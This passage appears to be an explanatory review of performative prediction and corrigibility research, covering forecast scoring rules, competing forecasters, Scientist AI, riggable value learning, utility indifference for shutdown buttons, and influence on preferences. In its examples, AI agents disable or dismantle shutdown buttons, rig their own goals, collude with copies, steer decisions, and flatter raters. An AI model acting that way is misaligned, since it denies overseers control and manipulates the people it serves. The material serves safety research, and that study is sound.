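Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits the system to a short list of answers that the operators consider safe. This rules out elaborate persuasion, but even a one-word answer can be self-fulfilling. If the system names the share that will rise most, investors may buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

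### Paying for advice about a decision

Even when forecasts are conditional, a forecaster can gain by steering the reader towards a more predictable action. In Hudson's example, patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without intensive care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster reports honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the expected quadratic payment is 0.84. If the forecaster falsely reports a 95% chance of dying with care, the hospital withholds it, and the expected payment rises to 0.91.

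Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a single forecaster. A symmetric rule doesn't take into account what the outcomes mean, so it pays as much for correctly predicting a death as for correctly predicting a survival. The impossibility result of Boeken and colleagues holds even if the decision maker takes every action with positive probability, so randomising is not enough unless the payment also changes.

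**Paying for results.** Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the decision maker pay the forecaster based on the outcome. If the hospital pays 1 for a survival and 0 for a death, honest forecasts earn 0.8 on average and the misleading ones earn 0.1. No report earns more on average than an honest one, because honest forecasts lead the decision maker to the best action. But many false reports earn just as much. The forecaster could put the risk of death with care at 50% instead of 20%, and the hospital would still provide the care.

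Boeken and colleagues remove these ties by adding a small reward for accuracy. Only a correct forecast for the best action then gets the maximum score. The total score is U + Δ × S′, where U is the decision maker's utility and S′ is a strictly proper score, both between 0 and 1. The weight Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, so that no gain in accuracy can make up for a worse action. In the hospital example, that difference is 0.7. With Δ = 0.5, honest forecasts score 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22, and the misleading ones score 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555.

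This method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and if the decision maker always maximises expected utility, knows a safe value for Δ and can write down her utility function. Hudson objects that writing down the function is often difficult, and that some outcomes might change what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it. The method also gives the forecaster a direct stake in events, so it is safe only if the payment matches what the decision maker really wants. Building an oracle was meant to avoid depending on such a match.

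The forecaster in the hospital misreports because a predictable outcome earns a higher score. Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to penalize it only for the *divergence*, the amount by which its expected score falls short of a correct forecaster's. For the quadratic rule, this is (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true probability after the forecast is made. The penalty no longer depends on how uncertain the outcome is, and it is zero only when the forecast is correct.

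The difficulty is that nobody knows q, and a single outcome is not enough to estimate the penalty. Any payment based on one yes-or-no outcome has an average that changes linearly with q, whereas (p − q)² contains q². With n ≥ 2 independent outcomes after the same forecast and action, the decision maker can charge

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where p̂ is the fraction of cases in which the event happened. The subtracted part corrects for chance variation in p̂. With two patients, the formula reduces to the product of the two errors, (Y₁ − p)(Y₂ − p), whose average is (q − p)² because the outcomes are independent. If the true risk of death is 20%, the charges are:

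| Outcome | Chance | Charge for forecasting 20% | Charge for forecasting 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 64% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| One dies | 32% | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Both die | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.01 |

Individual penalties are noisy, and some are negative, but on average the penalty is exactly the square of the forecaster's error. The decision maker needs to observe at least two outcomes for every action that the forecast might lead to. A hospital can do this because it treats many similar patients, but a newspaper cannot observe the same bank twice after the same forecast.

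Divergence scoring removes the reward for steering, but it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the better action. In the hospital example, the misleading pair of forecasts leads to no care, and its 90% forecast for that action is correct, so the penalty is zero, the same as for honest forecasts. A newspaper scored this way would likewise be indifferent between forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%.

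The decision maker can reward honest forecasts about every action by sometimes taking actions that look bad. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that she give every action a positive probability and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action she takes. If the hospital withholds care from 1% of patients at random, the forecaster's scores for those patients are multiplied by 100. On average, the forecast for each action then counts equally toward the score, however often the hospital takes that action, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision. But the hospital must deny care to some patients who need it. It must also know the exact probabilities and, if these are small, collect a lot of data.

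### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution uses two or more forecasters and pays each of them its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments always sum to zero. With two forecasters and the quadratic rule, the first one's expected payment is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The outcome's uncertainty affects both scores equally, so it cancels. The q² terms cancel too, so a single outcome is enough to calculate the payment.

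For each action, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast that anyone has given, and it then takes the action that looks best. Suppose each forecaster knows the true probabilities and takes the other's report as given. Hudson's proof that the hospital will choose correctly goes as follows for two forecasters:

1. Either forecaster can guarantee itself zero by copying the other's whole report. Since the payments sum to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
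2. No forecast can make an action look better than the best action really is. If one did, the hospital would choose an overstated action. The other forecaster could then tell the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the hospital would still listen to the more favourable forecast. It would expect more than zero, which contradicts step 1.
3. Neither forecaster can understate the best action. If one did, the other could tell the truth about it. By step 2 nothing else would look better, so the hospital would choose it, and the truthful forecaster would again expect more than zero.

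If both forecasters say the risk with care is 95%, either can switch to the true 20% and gain 0.75², or about 0.56, at the other's expense. The hospital only needs to know which forecast it prefers, so it doesn't have to write down a utility function.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this for every set of preferences only if it has this zero-sum form, apart from an added amount that depends solely on the other forecasters' reports. Developers who want this guarantee from a symmetric rule will therefore have to build in the competition.

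To handle many actions, the decision maker can split them into two halves, ask which half contains the better option, and repeat, so a thousand actions take about ten rounds. The actions must be described in enough detail, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence what she orders there. Forecasts for actions that the decision maker doesn't take may also be wrong, although a large error gives the rival a chance to profit. She can obtain honest forecasts for more actions by randomising, and unlike in Chen's method, she can leave out any action she would find unacceptable.

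Collusion is a more serious threat. Because the payments sum to zero, steering the hospital neither raises nor lowers the forecasters' total income. If both agree to say 95%, each receives zero, the same as if both were honest. Only the 0.56 that either could earn by betraying the other undermines the agreement. Hudson's theorem therefore doesn't protect against forecasters that can make binding agreements, or against copies of one model that share some outside goal and can rely on each other to cooperate. Cooperation can also help the decision maker. If she averages three or more forecasts, one honest forecaster may be unable to correct the rest, but several acting together could profit from exposing a liar.

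Removing the incentive to steer also depends on the forecasters having equal knowledge. A forecaster that knows more than its rival about one action expects to outscore the rival whenever the decision maker takes that action, so it again has a reason to steer the decision toward it. Hudson leaves a theory of unequal information to future work.

Hudson tested the method on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. He deliberately let the training signal pass through the forecasts' effect on the decision, so the networks could learn to manipulate that decision. Some networks trained without competition, while others competed against an exact copy of themselves or a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

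Without competition, the networks became most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising. With either kind of competition, accuracy across all actions improved and utility kept rising.

In another experiment, Hudson retrained networks that had already learnt to manipulate. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient, as one would expect, because the influence terms in the two identical scores cancel and leave only the accuracy term. Competition between slightly different versions reduced manipulation faster and further than the stop-gradient did. The results held under several changes to the set-up, including a different scoring rule and a different way of combining forecasts. However, the environment was small and artificial,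 and the networks had no goals beyond their scores and no way to make agreements.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system that has no preference about the effects of its forecasts. The design, called Scientist AI, separates a *Predictor*, which estimates probabilities, from a *Scaffold*, ordinary code that selects which estimates to release. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a broad set of initial assumptions on the data. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not describe a finished one.

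The design treats a published forecast as an intervention. The Predictor answers questions of the form "how likely is y if the system publishes the forecast q?", which Bengio and colleagues write as

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

x is the background information, Q̃ is the published forecast, and "do" means that the system sets the value of Q̃. For each q there is a single correct answer, so the Predictor has a well-defined target even when no forecast would stay true after publication. In effect, the Predictor learns the reaction map f, and the Scaffold searches for a q with f(q) = q. As with a stop-gradient, no learning signal must pass back through the published forecast into the Predictor. Developers can record what happens after publication and use it as ordinary data in a later training run.

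The central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which informally means that nothing in the training process may reward or select a Predictor because of what publishing its answers would cause. The requirement also applies to choosing between saved versions of the model.

The formal version uses relabellings of the future that leave the past and all initial probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. If σ is such a relabelling and σQ is the Predictor that gives Q's answers to the relabelled questions, the training loss J must satisfy J(Q) = J(σQ). Each training step must also treat Q and σQ alike. A loss that rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads would change under the swap, so it would violate the requirement. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry.

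The paper also shows where the protection ends. In its example, a number moves up or down at random, and published forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor with the symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image would be steering towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection is only as strong as the symmetries in the world, and the paper does not analyse how strong the protection is in practice.

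A Predictor that has not yet reached its target might still be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if publishing its answers would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. They measure the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This counts the effect of a *Guardrail*, which withholds any answer that the Predictor itself considers too risky to release. At every stage of training,

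probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction at a given level. The proof applies these limits at each level and averages over the levels. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at each level before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

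The design's safety therefore depends on C and R being small, which the theorem assumes but does not prove. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the Guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). However, the theorem does not assume independence, and nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

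Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument about coordination to harms that require many errors or very large ones. The argument is weaker for self-fulfilling forecasts, which may cause harm with only a few errors, since a single published number can start a bank run. They also need to assume that even a perfect Predictor would be safe behind the Guardrail, because many releases that are acceptable one by one could add up to a serious risk.

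Much of the remaining responsibility falls on the Scaffold. When several forecasts would each come true if published, it must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the bank-run example, a Scaffold that counted a run as harm would publish 10%. This choice still steers events, but it follows a rule that people wrote. Heitzig proposes a rule that removes the Scaffold's discretion by having it report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

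If no forecast would come true, the Scaffold may publish the one with the smallest gap between q and f(q). This choice can decide what happens, even though it sounds neutral. In the lockdown example, the gap is smallest just above the 50% threshold, so a Scaffold that minimised it would trigger the lockdown.

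## What happens when the agent's probabilities weight its goals?

An agent that never publishes a forecast can still gain by steering its own probabilities, as the child does when it asks the parent who will recommend the easier career. For an agent with two possible goals, let p be its probability that goal 1 is the right one, and let u₁(a) and u₂(a) measure how well action a satisfies each goal. The action can also change p. The agent tries to maximise

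p × u₁(a) + (1 − p) × u₂(a).

Suppose a town planner has to divide a plot of land between a playing field and a garden, without knowing which the residents will want once the work is finished. If the field's share of the land is a, then u₁ = a and u₂ = 1 − a. People tend to grow fond of what they see being built, so the probability that they will want the field is p = 0.3 + 0.6a.

If the planner holds p fixed, she gives all the land to the field when p is above 50% and all of it to the garden when p is below 50%. At exactly 50%, every plan looks equally good to her. Three plans are therefore self-consistent:

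| Share for the field | Probability that residents want the field | Best plan at that probability | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | No field | 0.7 |
| 1/3 | 50% | Any | 0.5 |
| 1 | 90% | All field | 0.9 |

The plan in the middle row is unstable. If she plans to give the field 35% of the land, p is 51% and she switches to all field. If she plans to give it 32%, p is 49.2% and she switches to all garden.

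A planner who accounts for her plan's effect on p maximises 0.7 − a + 1.2a², which is 0.7 for all garden, 0.9 for all field and lower than 0.9 everywhere in between. She builds the field because she can make residents 90% likely to want a field but at most 70% likely to want a garden. However, they would probably have preferred a garden if she had built one.

Suppose that residents miss whatever they don't get, so that p = 0.8 − 0.6a. If the planner holds p fixed, a plan for all field lowers p to 20%, so she switches to all garden, which raises p to 80% and makes her switch back. Only an even split is consistent. If she accounts for her plan's effect on p, she also chooses an even split, but only because this example is symmetric. With p = 0.9 − 0.6a, the consistent share for the field is 67% and the optimal one is 58%.

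### The scoring rule inside the objective

Suppose the planner instead values each use at the logarithm of its share, so that u₁ = ln a and u₂ = ln(1 − a), and that p = 0.2 + 0.5a. With p fixed, the slope of her objective, p/a − (1 − p)/(1 − a), is zero at a = p. The only consistent plan satisfies a = 0.2 + 0.5a, which gives a = 0.4. If she instead accounts for how her choice of a changes p, she gives the field only about 18% of the land. The probability that residents want it is then about 29%, and her expected value rises from −0.673 to −0.638.

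This has the same mathematical form as the logarithmic scoring rule, with the field's share a in place of the announced forecast and the planner's objective in place of the forecaster's expected payment. The planner shrinks the field to make the result less uncertain, and a forecaster exaggerates for the same reason.

Any objective of this form contains a proper scoring rule, provided that a best action exists for each p. Let a*(p) be that action, and pay a forecaster who reports p the amount u₁(a*(p)) if goal 1 is right and u₂(a*(p)) if goal 2 is right. A forecaster who believes q can do no better than report q, because a*(q) is by definition the best action at q. The expected payment for honesty is

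G(p) = max over a of [p × u₁(a) + (1 − p) × u₂(a)].

For each action, the expression in brackets is a straight line in p. At each p, G(p) is the value of the highest line, so G is convex. In the linear example, G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p.

Convexity makes both honest learning and manipulation valuable. If the planner's p is 50% and her actions can't change what residents want, G is 0.5. A survey that reveals their wishes moves p to 0 or 1, and G is 1 either way. The survey spreads p out but leaves its average at 50%, whereas building the field changes the average. Researchers have used this difference to define acceptable learning.

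### Learning a goal, or choosing it

The forum post *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, making cakes and causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and may first ask its programmer which goal is right. If it judges its future actions by its current values, it counts one cake as 0.5 and three deaths as 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent avoids learning which goal is right.

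If the agent instead judges each outcome by the values it will hold in that outcome, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it asks. But if it has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values change only when it hears the answer, so it doesn't ask. A commenter on a later post, *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, compares the agent to a child who takes a cookie without asking because he knows his mother would forbid it.

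*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes that no action should change the expected future probability that a goal is right, and calls this "conservation of expected ethics". Beliefs about facts already obey such a rule, because someone who expects evidence to raise her confidence on average should be more confident now.

Armstrong and colleagues extended the condition to an agent that acts over many steps. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

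Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, starting from any point in the history. (The sums run over histories and reward functions, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Today's expectation is then always the average of tomorrow's possible expectations, which mathematicians call a martingale. The town planner's process is riggable, since p is 30% if she builds no field and 90% if she builds only a field.

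A stricter condition is that the right goal depends only on facts about the environment μ. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some set of probabilities P(R | μ) exists for which

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over possible environments. Actions can then reveal which environment the agent is in, but they can't alter which goal is right there.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose the child adopts whichever career the parent it asks recommends, and each parent is independently equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

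In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each colour remains 50% likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the goals, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

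Armstrong's 2015 paper closes this loophole by requiring the condition to hold given any fact. In the chess example, once the coin has landed heads, the probability that the agent wants white to win is 1 or 0 depending on whether it swapped the goals, so the swap violates the stricter rule. The rule also covers statements that mix facts and values. An agent that hears "the right goal is the hard one" may still give each goal a 50% probability, but it now expects to achieve less, so it would rather not hear the statement. Armstrong had no general method for building an agent that obeys the rule, and thought the rule might be too strong to be useful.

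Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the uninfluenceable process may use strange goals, such as 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents say "banker". It also leads to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would still lose on purpose.

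### Doing worse by every goal

A rigging agent may do worse by every goal it is considering. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs 1 whichever goal is right:

| | Ask mother | Ask father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by the banker's goal | 9 | 10 |
| Reward by the doctor's goal | 0 | 1 |
| Goal the child adopts | Banker | Doctor |
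| Reward the child counts | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both goals, but the child asks the mother because it compares 9 with 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the goals leads an optimal agent to make one.

They also trained agents in a small grid world. Money lies one step north of the start and is worth 10 to a banker, while a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one step away and the mother two. An agent that asks neither parent gives each goal a weight of one half. For comparison, they trained a *counterfactual* learner, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, and treated that goal as the correct one.

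| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent's best plan | Reward it counts | Reward by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

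In the first two rows, the agents already know what the parents will say. The ordinary agent asks a pointless question in one case and avoids a useful one in the other.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself. This no longer helps if the goal is the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, because the agent's own note is no evidence of what that reward would have been. But people then can't correct the goal by changing their minds later. Armstrong and colleagues expect any process that people can modify while it runs to be almost certainly riggable.

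*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a partial way round this. In its example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to people with wristbands. The robot's expected reward is about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. A human checks the identity cards of 1% of the guests, and the designers can make the reward depend only on drinks sold to those guests and what their cards show. The robot usually can't tell whom the human has checked, so its best policy is to serve only people it believes are adults. The reward still depends on the human check, but the robot can't influence the result of the check.

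### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

Designers can also leave the agent able to influence its goal but remove the gain from doing so. In Armstrong's version, when an agent switches from goal u to goal v, its reward becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

This *indifference correction* subtracts the reward the agent expects under the new goal and adds the reward it would have expected under the old one.

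Suppose the child starts with the doctor's goal and would switch if its mother said "banker". If asking her doesn't reduce the reward, the banker's reward of 10 becomes 10 − 10 + 1 = 1, the same as the reward for asking the father. If asking her reduces the reward by 1, the banker's reward becomes 9 − 9 + 0 = 0, so the child asks the father. Armstrong proves that the agent pursues only its original goal u before the switch and only its new goal v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

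Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, first proposed the correction for an AI that people might need to destroy. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse it for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a₁, sees whether anyone presses the button, and then acts again. Let U_N be its normal goal and U_S a goal that rewards shutting down. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus

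E[U_N | not pressed, a₁] − E[U_S | pressed, a₁].

Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Without the correction, it expects 6 if it leaves the button alone. If disabling the button reduces its reward by 1, it would still do so, because it would then expect 9. The correction adds 8 to the shutdown reward, so the agent expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it.

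The definition looks circular, because the correction depends on what the agent expects to do later, which depends on its rewards, which include the correction. Soares and colleagues avoid this by making the correction depend only on a₁. The correction then adds the same amount to every later option, so it can't change which one the agent chooses.

### What indifference fails to prevent

With the correction, the agent's expected reward is E[U_N | not pressed, a₁], whatever the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues show that this causes two failures:

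- **The agent doesn't prepare for shutdown.** Suppose it writes software for construction machines. Making them stop when someone presses the button costs 1 unit of U_N, and failing to do so would cost 1,000 units of U_S after a press. The correction refunds the 1,000 units, so the agent saves the 1 unit and builds machines that won't stop.
- **The agent manages the news.** Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, "not pressed" implies heads, and it expects 10.

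The agent also has no reason to protect the button, and may dismantle it for parts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder correction, which sets the reward for shutdown to whatever the system expects once it has reached the button. This version doesn't even reliably stop the agent from avoiding the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the agent has no incentive to keep the correction itself, since deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward.

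A later method, *causal indifference*, replaces "if nobody presses the button" with "if we set the button to unpressed". As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it, the agent maximises

E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)].

This blocks the path from the agent's action to the button, much as a stop-gradient blocks the path from a forecast to the outcome, but keeps the action's other effects. The arm no longer helps, because the coin is equally likely to land tails when the button is set to unpressed. The agent also makes its machines stop, because it now counts the full loss of 1,000 units after a press.

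Neither version gives the agent a reason to tell people what they need to know to press the button at the right time, even if it gains nothing by deceiving them. Carey and Everitt can prove that these agents are safe only by assuming that an indifferent agent will leave its overseers vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would do more harm than stopping it.

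Researchers also disagree about how indifferent an agent should be. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a construction that works for any goal and keeps the original requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press of the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

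### When the agent changes what people want

The child's parents might know which career is right, but the town's residents may have no settled wish for the planner to discover, because the building work helps to form what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model cases like the planner's by letting both the state of the world and the person's reward function change in response to the agent.

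In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first time it does, its reward is −100 because Bob objects. He then becomes a conspiracy theorist, and each later recommendation gives a reward of 100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, it does better by influencing him when there are three or more steps. Under his original preferences the system should never show him this material, and under his new ones it always should, so no policy is best under both.

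Judging everything by a person's original preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition turns him into an unhappy poet who no longer wants to write. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the same objective would keep him one.

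Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious problem with each:

| Preferences used to judge the agent | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Can lock preferences in, or still change them |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on improving them, and can still change them |
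| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set that the designer selects as correct | Requires a contested choice, and can still lead away from that set |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the agent at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction |

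They compare standard chatbot training on human ratings to the second row, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem in general, because a shorter horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob but encourages clickbait, which earns attention now and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon discourages clickbait but restores the incentive to convert Bob.

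More fundamentally, the same mathematics can describe both influence that people welcome and influence that they resent. Carroll and colleagues show that changing only the story in Bob's example can make the influence seem desirable. The town planner may have manipulated the residents or given them a playing field that they came to love. Her probabilities and rewards are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which description is right.

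Work from 2026 focuses more on influence on preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that hold people to their past preferences will become steadily more misaligned as society changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and proposes to measure and govern it over time. Measurement could show how much a system has changed people's preferences, but governing that influence also requires judging which changes are acceptable, which none of the eight objectives does reliably.

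## What happens when the agent's expectation is its target?

The town planner's probabilities decided how much each of her goals counted, but an agent's expectation can also be the goal itself. Suppose a shop manager forecasts next month's sales and loses pay in proportion to the square of her error. She can also control sales, for example by changing the opening hours. If she aims for sales of a, and chance adds variation with variance σ², her expected loss after forecasting p is

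(a − p)² + σ².

Here the forecast p is an amount instead of a probability. Whatever she forecasts, her best action is a = p, so the reaction map is f(p) = p. Every level of sales she can reach is a fixed point. None attracts or repels nearby forecasts, because a forecast of 80, for example, leads to average sales of 80 and leaves no error to correct. The instruction to be accurate doesn't restrict how much the shop sells.

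The manager can still gain by reducing σ². Suppose sales typically vary by 10% around whatever level she aims for, so her expected loss is (a − p)² + 0.01a². If she forecasts 100, her best aim is 100/1.01, or about 99. If she then forecasts 99, her best aim is about 98. If she repeats this every month, sales halve after about 70 months. The only fixed point left is zero. If she chooses her forecast and aim together, she will forecast zero and close the shop immediately.

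The owner could also penalise her for missing the level of sales he wants. If he wants 100 and the penalty is 0.01(a − 100)², she settles at 50, where a small change in her aim raises one loss by as much as it lowers the other.

### Expectations as reference points

For Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper, buying and not buying could both be self-fulfilling plans at the same price. How wide the range of such prices is depends on her *gain-loss utility*, the part of her utility that comes from comparing the outcome with what she expected. Suppose gains again count as much as consumption, but losses now count three times as much as gains. She considers an item that is worth v to her and costs c:

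- If she expected to buy, buying gives her v − c. Walking away gives her a gain of c in money and a loss of 3v for the missing item, or c − 3v in total. She buys if c is at most 2v.
- If she expected not to buy, walking away gives her 0. Buying gives her v − c from consumption, a gain of v and a loss of 3c, or 2v − 4c in total. She walks away if c is at least v/2.

If the item is worth $100 to her, the plans to buy and not to buy are therefore both self-fulfilling at any price between $50 and $200. She may also be unsure what she will do. At a price of $100, she buys if she thought her chance of buying was above 50%, and at $150 if she thought it was above 80%. At each price, the two plans are attracting fixed points, and the threshold is a repelling one.

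Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person can choose among the plans she would carry out. They call the best of these, judged in advance, the *preferred personal equilibrium*. If nothing is uncertain, a plan that she expects and carries out involves no gains or losses. Buying is then worth v − c and not buying is worth 0, so she buys only if the price is below $100. They prove that, without uncertainty, people who choose this way behave exactly as ordinary utility theory predicts.

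Uncertain prices change this. Suppose the shopper expected to get the $100 item free with probability q, and otherwise to find it too expensive. If the price unexpectedly falls in between, she will pay up to $50 × (1 + q). Her limit rises from $55 when q is 10% to $95 when q is 90%, because a greater expectation of getting the item makes her more attached to it. But if she was sure she would buy at a low price, expecting a lower price reduces the most she will pay. She will pay up to $120 if she expected to pay $40, but only up to $110 if she expected to pay $20.

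Her expectations can even make her worse off than if the shop were closed. Suppose the item will be free or cost $50, with equal probability. Her only self-fulfilling plan is to buy at both prices. This gives her $75 of consumption utility on average, but paying $50 feels like a loss compared with getting the item free. If losses counted nine times as much as gains, an extreme figure, her expected gain-loss utility would be −$100 and her expected total utility would be −$25. She would do better never to buy, but she can't expect to follow that plan because she would take the item if it were free.

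Like the shop manager, a person with this kind of utility gains by making outcomes less variable. Take an even chance of $0 or $100, with losses again counting three times as much as gains. If she expects this gamble, she compares each outcome with both $0 and $100. A quarter of the comparisons are gains of $100 and a quarter are losses of $100, so her gain-loss utility is 25 − 75 = −50. This cancels the gamble's average value of $50, so if she plans ahead she will prefer any certain amount of money to the gamble.

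At the last moment, however, her choice depends on what she expected. If she expected the gamble, she will give it up only for $50 or more, but if she expected a certain amount, she will keep anything from $33.33 up. With $40 on offer, she will choose whichever option she expected, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* derives a more general result of this kind, in which people are less averse to a risk if they expected to take it.

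### Games in which beliefs affect payoffs

In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced *psychological games*, in which a player's payoff can depend on beliefs as well as on what everyone does. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she tips less than she thinks the driver expects. If she starts with w dollars, tips m and thinks he expects μ, her utility is

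w − m − 2 × max(μ − m, 0).

Each dollar she holds back saves her one dollar but makes her feel guilt as bad as losing two, so she tips μ. Any expectation of a tip she can afford is therefore self-fulfilling, just as any expected level of sales was for the shop manager. The passenger would be happiest if the driver expected nothing.

In a *psychological Nash equilibrium*, all players' beliefs are correct, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and no player can gain by changing strategy while those beliefs stay the same. Kőszegi and Rabin's definition also holds expectations fixed.

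Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that such equilibria exist, and *Psychological Nash Equilibria under Ambiguity* (De Marco, Romaniello and Roviello, 2021) extends the result to players with imprecise beliefs. With precise beliefs, an equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many actions and may randomise, and if expected payoffs change continuously with beliefs and strategies. In the proof, each set of strategies determines the beliefs that would be correct for it, and those beliefs determine each player's best replies. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some set of strategies is among its own best replies.

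A game that has an equilibrium may have several. In a game that De Marco and colleagues adapt from the 1989 paper, John invites Anne to dinner. She gets 2 + 2p if she accepts and 3 − p if she declines, where p is the probability she thinks John assigns to her accepting. She accepts if p is above 1/3 and declines if it is below, so there are equilibria at p = 0, 1/3 and 1, where she gets 3, 2.67 and 4 respectively. If John expects her to decline, she declines, although she would be happier in the equilibrium where he expects her to accept.

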